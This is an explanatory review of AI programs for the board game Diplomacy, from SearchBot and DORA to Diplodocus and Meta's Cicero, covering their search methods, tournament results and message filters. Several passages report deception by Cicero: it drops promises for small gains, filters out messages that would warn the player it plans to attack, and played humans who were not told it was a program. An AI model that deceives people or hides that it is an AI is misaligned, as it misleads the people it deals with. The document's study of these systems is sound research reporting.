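### How SearchBot chooses its orders

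The first of these programs was SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues built around an imitation model similar to DipNet. They trained the model on 46,148 games from webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. Before every move, SearchBot runs a search that tries to improve on the imitation model's choice:

1. The imitation model lists the likeliest sets of orders for each of the seven players, usually five for every unit that the player has. France starts with three units, so it gets 15 candidates.
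2. The program simulates the coming turn. Each player picks one of their candidates, at first completely at random.
3. To value the resulting position, the program lets the imitation model play all seven countries for two or three more moves. A value function then estimates each player's final sum-of-squares score.
4. For each player, the program works out how much better or worse each candidate would have done against the other six players' choices. It adds the difference to a running total, the candidate's "regret".
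5. The program simulates the turn again, and each player now picks candidates in proportion to their regrets, ignoring any that are negative.
6. After 256 to 4,096 repetitions, the program draws its real orders from its own latest probabilities.

This method is called regret matching. If *b_t* stands for the opponents' choices in repetition *t*, *v* for the estimated value and *π_t* for the player's current probabilities, the regret of candidate *a* changes as follows:

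R_{t+1}(a) = R_t(a) + v(a, b_t) − Σ π_t(a′) · v(a′, b_t)

The French player with one army must cover either Paris or Brest. France starts at 50% for each, and in the first simulation the English army goes to Paris. If covering Paris would have been worth 16% of the points and covering Brest 10%, the average is 13%. The regrets are then +3 and −3 points, so France covers Paris every time in the next simulation. England soon shifts towards Brest because its regret is higher there, France follows, and both keep switching. But their average play over many repetitions settles near a mixture that neither side can exploit. As with self-play, the mathematical guarantee doesn't extend to seven-player Diplomacy, so Gray and colleagues had to test by experiment whether the method worked.

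SearchBot worked well against other programs. The imitation model alone averaged 20.2% against six DipNets, and adding search raised this to 51.1%. Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which assumes that its opponents will follow the imitation model and plays the best reply. Against six copies of that model, BRBot averaged 69.3%, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%. But it averaged only 11.1% against six SearchBots, because they do not keep making the mistakes its plan relies on.

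The search can also replace the usual human move with another for a very small estimated gain. On Turkey's first turn, the imitation model assigns a 62% probability to moving the army in Smyrna to Constantinople and 25% to moving it to Armenia, on Russia's border. One run of the search changed these probabilities to 3% and 83%, although the two moves' estimated scores differed by only one percentage point.

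### SearchBot against people

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, most of them with 24 hours per move. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57, for an average score of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players in the site's rating system. Most of these games used draw-size scoring, although SearchBot plans for sum-of-squares points. When Gray and colleagues rescored all the games by sum of squares, its average rose to 30.9%.

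These are strong results over a fair number of games, and slow games give people time to think. But the researchers kept fixing bugs and updating the model during the three months of play, so the rating covers a series of versions rather than one finished program.

Gray and colleagues also invited two experts, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, to look for weaknesses. The two had finished first and second at the 2017 world championship, which is a full-press event. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same program. They played 35 games against each program, five as each country. Their average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation model, and 5.7% against SearchBot itself. The score against SearchBot is equivalent to two outright wins in 35 games, and all of it came from games as France. The experts played SearchBot last, after practising against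 the two weaker programs, which should have helped them.

The paper's abstract calls SearchBot "unexploitable by expert humans", but two people and 35 games are too little evidence for that. In the researchers' own experiment, a machine opponent learned to exploit a faster, weaker program that imitates SearchBot. They used the imitation because SearchBot was too slow to train against directly. The exploiter averaged at least 42% against six copies of the imitation. SearchBot itself is probably harder to exploit, but nobody measured by how much.

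The former world champion Andrew Goff reviewed seven of the website games and scored them from 2 to 10 out of 10. He gave the 10 to SearchBot's win as England, the only game that made him think a program might one day beat people consistently. As Austria, SearchBot missed a winning attack on St Petersburg four turns in a row, and Goff thought any decent player would have found it. As France, it kept attacking Germany when it should have helped stop another player from winning.

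Gray and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in endgames. The number of possible moves grows very quickly with the number of units, so late in the game the candidate list sometimes contains no move that would prevent a loss. SearchBot was clearly much better than an average player on the site, but an expert would not regularly make these mistakes.

### Why self-play can fail with seven players

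SearchBot depends on human games for both its candidate orders and its value function. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead describes DORA, a program that starts with untrained networks and learns only by playing against itself. On each turn, DORA runs a regret-matching search. It then trains its policy to predict the orders the search produced and its value function to predict the resulting estimates.

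A program that learns this way also needs to find good moves that its policy would never propose. In one position, only two of Austria's more than 4 million legal sets of orders would drive a French army out of Tyrolia and leave it no safe retreat. An earlier version of the program missed both, but its human opponents quickly found them. DORA therefore takes the best sets of orders it has found so far, randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds the most promising result to its candidates.

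The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version, France against Austria, with the usual map and target of 18 centres. Five of webDiplomacy's leading players of this version took part, including the top-ranked one, and they could practise against DORA as often as they liked. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. It averaged 87% overall, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices. None of the five had a winning record against it. This is good evidence that DORA was superhuman at the two-player game, although a program trained specifically to exploit it won more than 85% of the time.

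In the seven-player game, the same method produced very different results:

| Single program | Six opponents | Average score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

Each program did badly when one copy of it played against copies of the other. The last two rows are the most surprising because the two versions of DORA differed only in the random numbers used in training.

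Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the need to coordinate. Suppose France and England can capture Burgundy from Germany if either one attacks and the other supports. If both players expect France to attack, neither gains by changing their orders alone, and the same is true if both expect England to attack. Both arrangements are therefore Nash equilibria, and self-play may settle on either one. But if one player expects France to attack and the other expects England to, both may attack or both may support, and Germany keeps Burgundy.

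In a two-player game such as Stratego, it wouldn't matter that the two sides had learned separately. Even if the game has several equilibria, a player who plays their part of any of them is guaranteed at least the same average result.

Self-play also gives a program no reason to learn the signals people use with each other. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), a machine learning conference, noted that people sometimes support a neighbour's move that would succeed anyway, just to propose an alliance.

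Starting from human games does not solve the problem by itself, because further self-play can gradually undo what the program learned from them. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program through self-play, starting from networks that imitated people. After 50,000 training updates it averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots, which play somewhat like people, but after 300,000 it averaged 28.4%.

DORA's only games among several people came a year later. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, entered a retrained version in a tournament in which each game had one program and six people. DORA averaged 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of 43. Its score was close to an equal share among seven players, which made it an ordinary player in this field, but that is a very poor result for a method that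 had beaten the best people at the two-player game.

The experts' 5.7% against six SearchBots does not prove that SearchBot is strong, because copies of a program coordinate with each other in ways that an outsider may not share. SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs, although a single DORA is only average among people. The advantage from coordination is probably smaller for SearchBot, which learned from human games, but it may explain some of the experts' low score.

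### piKL: searching without losing touch with human play

An imitation model plays like people but is often weaker than the players it copies, while an unrestricted search finds stronger moves but drifts away from human conventions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two in a method called piKL. Each player in the search tries to maximise their expected score minus a penalty for departing from human play:

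U_i = u_i(π_i, π_{−i}) − λ · KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here *π_i* is player *i*'s policy, *π_{−i}* stands for the other players' policies, *u_i* is the expected score and *τ_i* is the imitation model's policy. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / τ(a)]

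It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as a player puts more weight on moves that people rarely make.

Suppose France is choosing between two moves. Move A supports an English attack, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that a person would choose it. Move B is France's own attack, with a 20% chance. The search estimates that A is worth 0.20 of the points and B 0.23. If France copies the human probabilities, its expected score is 0.206 and there is no penalty. If it always plays B, its expected score is 0.23 and the divergence is log(1/0.2), or 1.61. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.161, which leaves 0.069, so France does better by copying people. With λ = 0.001 the penalty is less than 0.002, and always playing B is better.

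The best policy is usually a mixture, and a short derivation gives its formula. Hold the other players' policies fixed and write *Q(a)* for the expected score of move *a*. France wants the probabilities, adding up to 1, that maximise

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / τ(a)].

At the maximum, France cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one move to another. This means that Q(a) − λ · log[π(a) / τ(a)] must be the same for every move. Solving for π(a) gives

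π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". So the program starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the move's value. In the example, people's odds of playing B rather than A are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The formula multiplies these odds by exp(0.03/λ):

| λ | Factor | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 20.1 | 83% |
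| 0.001 | about 10^13 | almost 100% |

With the large λ, France barely departs from human habit to gain three points, and with the smallest λ it hardly considers habit.

In a real search the other players' policies aren't fixed, because the program assumes that all seven players are solving the same kind of problem. It therefore simulates the turn repeatedly, as SearchBot does, and updates each player's policy by this rule:

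π_t(a) ∝ exp{ [Q_{t−1}(a) + λ · log τ(a)] / (κ_{t−1} + λ) }

Q_{t−1}(a) is now the average value of move *a* against the other players' choices so far, and κ (kappa) shrinks towards zero as the search goes on. Early in the search, when the estimates are still rough, the larger κ spreads the probabilities more evenly. If λ and κ are both 0.01 in the example, France plays B 69% of the time, and this rises to 83% as κ falls to zero.

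With a moderate penalty for departing from human play (λ = 0.1), Jacob and colleagues' program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model did. Against six copies of that model, it scored 1.4 times as much as the model itself would have in its place. With a smaller penalty (λ = 0.001), the program scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty, so staying a little closer to human play made it stronger, at least against opponents that imitate people.

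### Diplodocus and its mixed population of players

A program that uses a single λ models all players as equally attached to habit. The 2022 tournament paper replaced the single λ with a range of values, in a method called DiL-piKL. In each simulation, the program draws a separate λ for every player, choosing 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 with equal probability. In the example, averaging over the four values gives a probability of about 77% that a French player chooses B. The program therefore plans for a mixture of opponents, some who follow convention and some who mostly calculate.

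The program then plays its own moves with the lowest value, 0.0001, so it comes close to the best reply to this mixed population. A best reply to the imitation model alone, like BRBot's, would rely too heavily on blunders that real players rarely make. On the first turn the program uses higher values, so its openings are more varied and more like people's.

Diplodocus combines this search with self-play. It trains much like DORA, but it starts from human games, and its search penalizes departures from the same imitation model throughout training. This prevents the gradual drift that had hurt the earlier programs. The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. In games among a mixed group of programs, they averaged 29% and 28%, compared with 13% for DORA and 7% for SearchBot.

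### The 200-game tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then tested both versions of Diplodocus against people, along with DORA and a new version of BRBot. Each program played 50 games, each against six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts and came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. They knew that every game included a program but not which country it played. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by results, to give them no reason to collude.

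Players had five minutes per turn. Each game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each in-game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913. Players knew these odds but not which year would be the last, so they could not plan a last-turn stab with certainty. The contractor that ran the tournament mistakenly ended many of roughly the first 80 games too early. Diplodocus had trained on the intended odds, so the mistake does not obviously favour it.

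The table shows the leading participants and DORA out of the 43 who played at least five games. The ranking uses Elo ratings, adjusted for the countries each player drew. The margins are one standard error.

| Rank | Participant | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
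| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 7 | Human | 102 | 18% ± 8% | 8 |
| 8 | Human | 96 | 17% ± 3% | 51 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one of them played only two games and the other only one.

Both versions scored about three standard errors above the equal share of 14.3%, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Their lead over the best people is much less certain. The person in fifth place averaged 22% over 57 games, five percentage points less than Diplodocus-High, and the standard error of that difference is also about five points. It would take roughly 200 games each to separate the two with reasonable confidence. Diplodocus-High's lead of 19 Elo points over the person in second place is also small, corresponding to an expected score of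 about 28% where the other player would average 25%. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results do not conclusively show Diplodocus to be better than the best human players.

The people at the top of the table are the most successful of 39, and some of them probably rank there partly because they were lucky over a few games. Their averages would be more likely to fall than to rise if they played more, so the table may understate how well the programs compare with them.

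Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed games by the four programs without knowing which was which. Each expert saw seven games by each program, one for every country. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, two choosing Diplodocus-Low and one Diplodocus-High. They otherwise disagreed sharply, with one calling Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another calling it "very weak". Each expert had a different set of games, so some of the disagreement may come from the games rather than their standards. Either way, seven games are evidently too few for an expert to judge a program's strength reliably.

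### Is this expert level?

There is good evidence that Diplodocus plays fast, anonymous no-press games at expert level, if an expert is someone who finishes near the top of a mixed field over many games. Its two versions came first and third, and the difference between them and the leading people is within the margin of error. SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of players on a website, which adds some support from slower games because Diplodocus did much better than SearchBot when they played in the same pool of programs.

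The case that AI systems equal the world's best no-press players is weaker. The published ranking lists the participants only as "Human", so readers cannot tell how many leading specialists took part or where they finished. Because play was anonymous, people also had little chance to learn how Diplodocus plays and adjust to it. Moore and Fried did play repeatedly against a known opponent, but it was SearchBot, and they faced six copies of it at once.

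More recent programs have probably raised the standard. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is a language model trained to choose orders one unit at a time, using values from a search with piKL, a variant of which Cicero's planner also uses. It outperformed Cicero in no-press games with 1.5% as much training data. *Richelieu* (2024), also built on a language model, scored about 10% higher than Cicero in no-press play. Both comparisons come from games between programs, not against people.

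None of these matches tested whether a program can win by talking. Goff thought that SearchBot's tactics were good enough once it had a decent start, but doubted that it would get one in a game with conversation. Goff wrote that luck largely decides who is attacked early in no-press play, while players in the full game can do a great deal to influence it. One of the experts who reviewed Diplodocus-High had a similar concern. The program made little effort to cooperate and relied on its tactics, as many great no-press players do, and the expert predicted that this style "will not hold up in press games".

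## How Cicero plans and talks

Diplodocus did well against strong players in games without conversation. Cicero uses the same kind of search but also has to negotiate. Its planning system alone chooses the moves, and a language model writes messages to fit them.

### One turn

Suppose Cicero is France in the Burgundy example and needs support from the English army in Belgium. While the players negotiate, Cicero repeats a cycle that Bakhtin and colleagues describe in their paper:

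1. Read the board, the latest orders and Cicero's conversations, and predict the orders that people in each player's place would probably choose.
2. Adjust these predictions with a search that also takes into account what each player stands to gain.
3. Choose the French orders that do best against the predicted orders of the other six players.
4. Pick the orders to propose to England, such as support from Belgium. The French and English orders together form the "intent" of the next message.
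5. Generate several candidate messages that fit this intent.
6. Reject candidates that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would probably hurt Cicero's position, and send one of the others.
7. When a reply arrives, start again from step 1.

When time runs out, Cicero submits the orders from its latest plan. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives an example of a message that this intent might produce: "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?" If England refuses, Cicero predicts English support to be less likely in its next round of predictions and may defend instead of attacking.

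### The language model

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. It learned first from general internet text, then from 12.9 million messages that people sent in 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. For each message, the model predicted the wording from the sender's earlier conversations, the board, recent orders, the sender's rating and an intent. During play, Cicero always sets the rating to that of the top fifth of players.

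The model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Cicero's developers said this usually covers only a few turns of conversation when they answered questions online as MetaAI_Official in December 2022. The model that predicts orders from conversation has a similar limit. By 1905, Cicero may therefore no longer be able to read a promise from 1902, while a person could still remember it or scroll back to find it.

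Opening messages were a separate problem because no earlier conversation had set their style, so Diplomacy experts wrote a set of good openings. Before Cicero writes its first message, the program inserts two of these into the history, as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. The experts' examples help shape the style of Cicero's greetings, but not the plan behind them. Brown and colleagues tested this with 121 pairs of messages, and people preferred the version with expert examples 73% of the time.

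### Labelling old messages with intents

The records of human games contain messages and orders but not what each sender intended, so the researchers had to add the intents themselves. They defined a message's intent as the orders its sender and recipient would most likely give, on this turn and the next few, if they said nothing more after it.

The simplest approach would be to use the orders that the two players actually gave. But a player who promises support and then attacks would teach the model that offers of support go with attacks. An honest player may also change plans after a later message. Brown and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict orders from conversation, and used its predictions as labels. They improved it in three ways:

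- They started from a model that had already learned to predict Diplomacy messages.
- They cut off each conversation at the message in question and added a line from each player saying that they had entered those orders. The model then made its prediction as if the two had just reached an agreement.
- They removed the 5% of turns in which a player had most likely lied. To find these, they estimated how likely it was that someone would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

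The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages that they had marked by hand. For a request to move Munich to Burgundy, for example, the predicted orders had to include that move. The basic model succeeded 77% of the time. The first improvement raised this to 87%, the second to 93% and the third to 97%. The third improvement, removing likely lies, added only about eight messages, so its benefit is uncertain, but the total gain of 20 percentage points is too large to be luck.

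That test measures the labels on human messages, not the messages that Cicero writes. For those, two experts judged what three versions of the language model wrote in 126 situations, before any filtering:

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
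| Conversation, game state and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Intents helped most with keeping to the plan, as their design would suggest. The experts were members of the research team and chose the situations because they were interesting, but they did not know which version had written each message. They judged "high quality" relative to an average human's message. Even the full model met that standard only slightly more than a third of the time, so these ratings do not suggest that its unfiltered writing was at expert level.

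Intents also make Cicero easier to study, because outsiders can read its plan at any moment. Noam Brown, one of its developers, says in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that many AI safety researchers liked Cicero because concrete actions steered what it wrote. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* uses Cicero's stored intents as a record of what it planned before anyone tried to persuade it, whereas people in the same games had to write down their planned moves for the researchers.

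### Predicting the other players

Cicero's predictions start with an imitation model that takes both the board and the conversations as input. Used alone, this model would be easy to trick. In one position where Cicero played England, the model gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia, which wanted that army to go elsewhere, then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85% probability to the convoy to Belgium.

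Brown and colleagues suggest that the model treated an effect as a cause. In human games, people usually send these thanks only after a real agreement, so the thanks are a good sign that the move will follow. A model that only imitates people will therefore make the move whenever someone sends the thanks.

The search corrects for this by weighing the value of each move. It is a form of piKL, but the human play it stays close to now depends on the conversation. If a move looks likely only because someone has claimed an agreement, but would lose the player several points, the search lowers its probability.

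Cicero considers 35 sets of orders for each player. It draws 30 candidates from the imitation model and adds the 30 most promising from a faster model that ignores conversation. It then keeps the 35 that the imitation model rates most likely. MetaAI_Official says Cicero will also evaluate an unexpected move suggested by another player and play it if it is good. Other players can therefore improve Cicero's moves by giving it good advice.

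Conversations in Diplomacy are private, which complicates the search. If Cicero, as Italy, agrees with Austria to attack France, a search that treated this conversation as public would predict that France defends against an attack it has not heard about. Cicero therefore runs a separate search for each opponent, using only what the two of them have said to each other, so the plan with Austria does not affect the orders it predicts for France. In each search, the faster model fills in orders for the other five players.

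Separate searches create a new problem, because the other players also make private deals. Germany may have promised to support France into either Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero cannot know which. If it predicts the two players separately, half of its simulations will have Germany supporting a move that France does not make. The program therefore draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gives each a weight:

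w(a) = P(a) / [P(a_1) · P(a_2) · … · P(a_6)]

*P(a)* is the faster model's probability that the six players give this combination of orders, and the terms in the denominator are its probabilities for each player's orders alone. Suppose France is equally likely to choose either region, and Germany is equally likely to support either move. If their choices were independent, each of the four combinations would have a probability of 25%. If the model has learned from human games that the two matching combinations each occur 45% of the time, their weight is 0.45/0.25, or 1.8. The two mismatched combinations each occur 5% of the time and get a weight of 0.2. Cicero then plans mainly for the cases where France and Germany have coordinated, without knowing what they said to each other.

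### How far Cicero's own words bind it

Finally, Cicero chooses its own orders. It picks the set *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a),

where *u(a)* is the expected score against the predicted orders of the others, and *τ(a)* is the probability that a person would play *a* after the same conversations. The number λ is 0.003, which is very small. Suppose Cicero has promised England a quiet turn, and the imitation model therefore gives 90% to keeping the promise and 1% to a stab. The difference between the two logarithms is 4.5, and 0.003 times 4.5 is 0.0135. Cicero will therefore stab England if it expects to gain more than about 1.4 percentage points of the final score.

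Like Diplodocus, Cicero uses a range of values for λ when it searches for other players' orders. Its range runs from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments. Some of these simulated opponents stick much more closely to what they have said than Cicero does. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that Cicero has more leeway so that it can depart from the usual human move when that move is poor. The same leeway lets Cicero drop an agreement for a fairly small gain. Its earlier messages may still have been sincere, because each one matched its plan at the time.

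### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the planning with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, though both would gain from peace. Cicero has just offered to end the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers then tried three different replies from England.

In the first, England accepts and offers to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It moves its own fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

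In the second, England refuses because France has been attacking it all game and might betray it. Cicero estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack, keeps its armies on the coast, and sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third reply, England sounds as friendly as in the first but asks for more. It will leave the Channel if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. An imitation model might agree, since people who write such messages have often reached a deal. In Cicero's search, giving up both places leaves France too exposed, so Cicero pulls back the fleet, which is worth doing anyway, but keeps its armies where they are.

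In each of these cases, Cicero uses the conversation and England's interests to predict what England will do, without judging whether England is lying. Its developers say that the final program makes no explicit attempt to detect deception. A false promise matters only if it changes Cicero's prediction. Strong human players also ask whether a neighbour would profit from breaking a promise, but they can use other evidence too, such as how the neighbour has treated a third player. Cicero has very little access to such evidence.

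This is a single position that the researchers selected, so it explains how the program works but not how often it responds this well.

### Valuing positions in a game of deals

Every search relies on a value function, which is hard to learn well from human games alone. Those games provide only about 100,000 final results, and each result is weak evidence about the value of a position many turns earlier. Self-play can supply far more games, but simulating all the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

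The researchers found a way to do without them. They trained an imitation model on the orders of all seven players together. When France attacks Burgundy in human games, England is more likely than usual to support that exact attack, because the two have talked. A model that predicts all the orders at once learns such patterns without reading a single message. Cicero's training then improved this joint policy while holding it close to human play:

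p(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp[(Q_1(a_1) + Q_2(a_2) + … + Q_7(a_7)) / λ]

Here *a* is a full set of orders for all seven players, *τ(a)* is the probability of that set in human games, and each *Q* is one player's expected score from their own orders. The formula resembles ordinary piKL, but it starts from the joint probability and so keeps the coordination between players. With 35 options each, seven players have about 64 billion combinations. The program cannot evaluate them all, so it samples a small number and improves the policy gradually.

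Brown and colleagues compared the new value function with one trained by the method behind Diplodocus. Against six imitation programs that coordinated their orders, a program using the new function averaged 55% and one using the older function averaged 47%. In a mixed group of programs that did not coordinate, the older function did better, with 26% to the new one's 22%. So the new version is better only where players make deals, as people in full-press games do.

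The drawback of this saving is that the value function uses the board and recent orders but no messages. Cicero therefore assigns the same value to two positions with the same units and recent orders, even if Italy is a devoted ally in one and a furious former ally in the other.

### Choosing what to propose

After choosing its own orders, Cicero decides what to ask of the player it is writing to. It considers only orders that the search rates as plausible for that player and that a model of human conversation rates as plausible for a person to propose at this point. In both cases, "plausible" means at least a tenth as likely as the most likely option. If England's most likely orders have a probability of 40%, for example, any orders with a probability of at least 4% are plausible. Cicero then proposes the orders that meet both conditions and would help it most.

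This is a reasonable way to find deals, because the search gives weight to moves that benefit England, so many of the proposals will suit both sides. It also lets Cicero suggest something better than the player was planning. The orders for later turns, which help the language model talk about the future, come from imitation alone. Brown and colleagues left out planning for those turns to save time and because the future position is so uncertain.

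The researchers show how much the intent changes the messages by giving Cicero, as England, three different plans in the same position. When the plan is to take Belgium with French help, Cicero asks France for support. When the plan is to help France into Belgium, it offers support. The messages to Russia are less revealing. England attacks Russia in the Barents Sea in one plan but not in another, yet Cicero sends Russia the same message in both cases, politely asking whether it would mind an English army in Norway.

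### The filters

Language models often make false statements, and in Diplomacy one absurd message can make a player lose an ally. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so even a low error rate would have produced several bad ones. The program therefore runs each candidate message through a series of filters.

The first looks for nonsense using 16 classifiers, each trained to tell real human messages from faulty ones. To make the faulty messages, the researchers swapped the names of places and powers, removed part of the preceding conversation, or had a weak language model fill in gaps. Some classifiers specialise in common failings such as miscounting units, misusing "can't" and "won't", or giving bad reasons after "because". If any classifier rates a message as likely enough to be faulty, the program discards it.

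In a test on 362 messages, this filter caught 83% of the nonsense but also rejected many good messages. The researchers had adjusted it on a larger set of 1,448 messages, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. On that set, it caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages, so about two thirds of the messages it rejected were sensible. About 6% of the messages that passed were still nonsense. At that rate, Cicero would send around eight nonsensical messages per game, although other filters may stop some of them. In the league games, the nonsense filter rejected 53% of what the language model wrote.

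A second filter looks for messages that contradict the intent. It compares how likely Cicero's planned orders appear before and after the message. If Cicero intends to hold Paris and the message makes this look less likely, the program discards the message. In a test of 1,013 messages, the filter caught 13 of the 20 contradictory ones (65%) and also rejected 24% of the others. The 65% is a rough estimate because it rests on only 20 messages, and the true rate could easily be as low as 45% or as high as 80%.

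The third filter is needed because a message that faithfully reflects Cicero's intents may warn the victim of an attack. For each of eight candidate messages, the program predicts how the recipient would respond and estimates Cicero's score if it carries out its plan anyway. If Cicero is playing England and plans to enter Picardy, for example, a message that leads France to guard against the move gets a low estimate. When the eight estimates differ enough, which the researchers expected in about 15% of cases, the program discards the three messages with the lowest estimates and picks at random from the other five.

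Experts compared messages that this filter had accepted with ones it had rejected. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, modestly above the 50% expected by chance. Cicero avoids the worst messages and otherwise relies on the language model's imitation of good players. It does not look for the most persuasive wording, because it makes the final choice at random.

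Simpler rules block repeated messages, strings of very short messages, insults, and about 100 words and phrases. Those terms, such as "timezone" and "previous game", tended to make the model invent details of a personal life. Some errors still get through. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move to Venice. It later told Italy that it disliked the move, and Italy replied that Cicero had suggested it.

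### When to write

A player must also decide whom to write to and how often. Cicero uses a model trained on human habits for this, but most people write too little. The top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The researchers therefore added two rules by hand. Cicero tries to write to everyone on each turn of the first two years, and afterwards to any player whose help its plan involves.

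Speed was also a problem, because Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message and blitz players have only five minutes. The researchers gave each of the six conversations its own computer and used another to update the orders. A new message from England interrupts only the computer that is writing to England, so a message about to go to Germany may not reflect what England has just said. People can make the same mistake, though they cannot hold six conversations at once.

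### What Cicero cannot plan

In a Communications of the ACM essay, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis call Cicero a marvel but emphasise how much of it people designed by hand for this one game. They doubt that it could cope with a different map or slightly different rules, though a human player probably could. AlphaZero, which learned Go entirely from self-play, could retrain for a larger board with little human work, whereas Cicero would need people to play another 125,000 games first. An expert's understanding would carry over to a variant much better than Cicero's training, though this does not count against Cicero's level at the standard game.

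Cicero's use of intents also limits how it negotiates in the standard game. An intent is a list of orders, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot represent everything a negotiator might want to do with a message. Cicero's planner cannot decide to reveal a secret at the right moment, ask a question because the answer would be useful, or explain a move to calm an ally. Cicero does ask questions and give reasons, but only because the language model has learned that people do so at such points. It might tell Russia about Turkey's plans, but not as part of a plan to start a war between them, as a good player might.

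The researchers considered richer intents that would also cover a message's tone or the moves of third parties. They rejected them because they are harder to label in old messages and harder for the planner to choose. Unusual combinations could also fall outside what the language model had learned from human games.

Cicero plans its messages only around the current turn's orders and does not model how they will affect relationships later in the game. This is its most serious limit in a game about alliances. It cannot work out that a small favour to Italy in 1902 would make Italy more willing to help in 1905, or that a lie now would make its next promise less believable. It may still behave well towards allies, because it imitates people who do and because its value function has learned how games tend to go after certain orders.

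Meta said in its announcement that Cicero can deduce that it will need a particular player's support later in the game, and then devise a strategy to win that player's favour. The published design has no component that does this, but a sample negotiation on Meta's project page shows why it can look that way. Cicero, playing Austria, recommends that Italy attempt a "lepanto", an attack on Turkey by sea that takes several turns, and promises to help the following year. Italy agrees, and the two form an alliance. The advice is sound, and an experienced Austrian player would give it too. But the lepanto is a standard opening that appears often in human games, so Cicero could recommend it by imitation, without calculating what Italy's goodwill would be worth a few years later.

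## Cicero's forty games against people in 2022

The main evidence that Cicero plays full-press Diplomacy well comes from 40 games in a blitz league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Cicero played against six people in each game, and its 82 opponents across all the games did not know they were playing a program. It averaged 25.8% of the points, and Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that it had reached human level.

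### The league

The league used five-minute turns, sum-of-squares scoring and a fixed end in the game year 1908. The 40 games took 72 hours, an average of just under two hours each.

Meta's researchers originally wanted to test Cicero with 24 hours per move. MetaAI_Official explained in the online question session that a game at that pace can take months, so they could not have collected enough games.

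Members of the online Diplomacy community designed the league, but someone on Meta's team, whom the developers call Markus, also helped organise it. This is presumably Markus Zijlstra, whom the Cicero paper credits with Diplomacy expertise. Markus got people to play a lot of games and tried to keep a good balance of players, so Meta had some influence over who took part. There is no sign that Meta chose weak opponents, but a fully independent organiser would have made the test more convincing.

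### Keeping the program secret

webDiplomacy has a general notice that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of games include programs. Meta did not tell the league's players that their games included one, so they had no chance to agree beforehand. Players could not see each other's usernames during a game, and Cicero used more than one account. When Meta revealed the program afterwards, it asked the participants for permission to publish the conversations. In *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2022), the negotiation researcher Jonathan Gratch says that people should ideally agree to deal with an AI, and that it should not deceive them.

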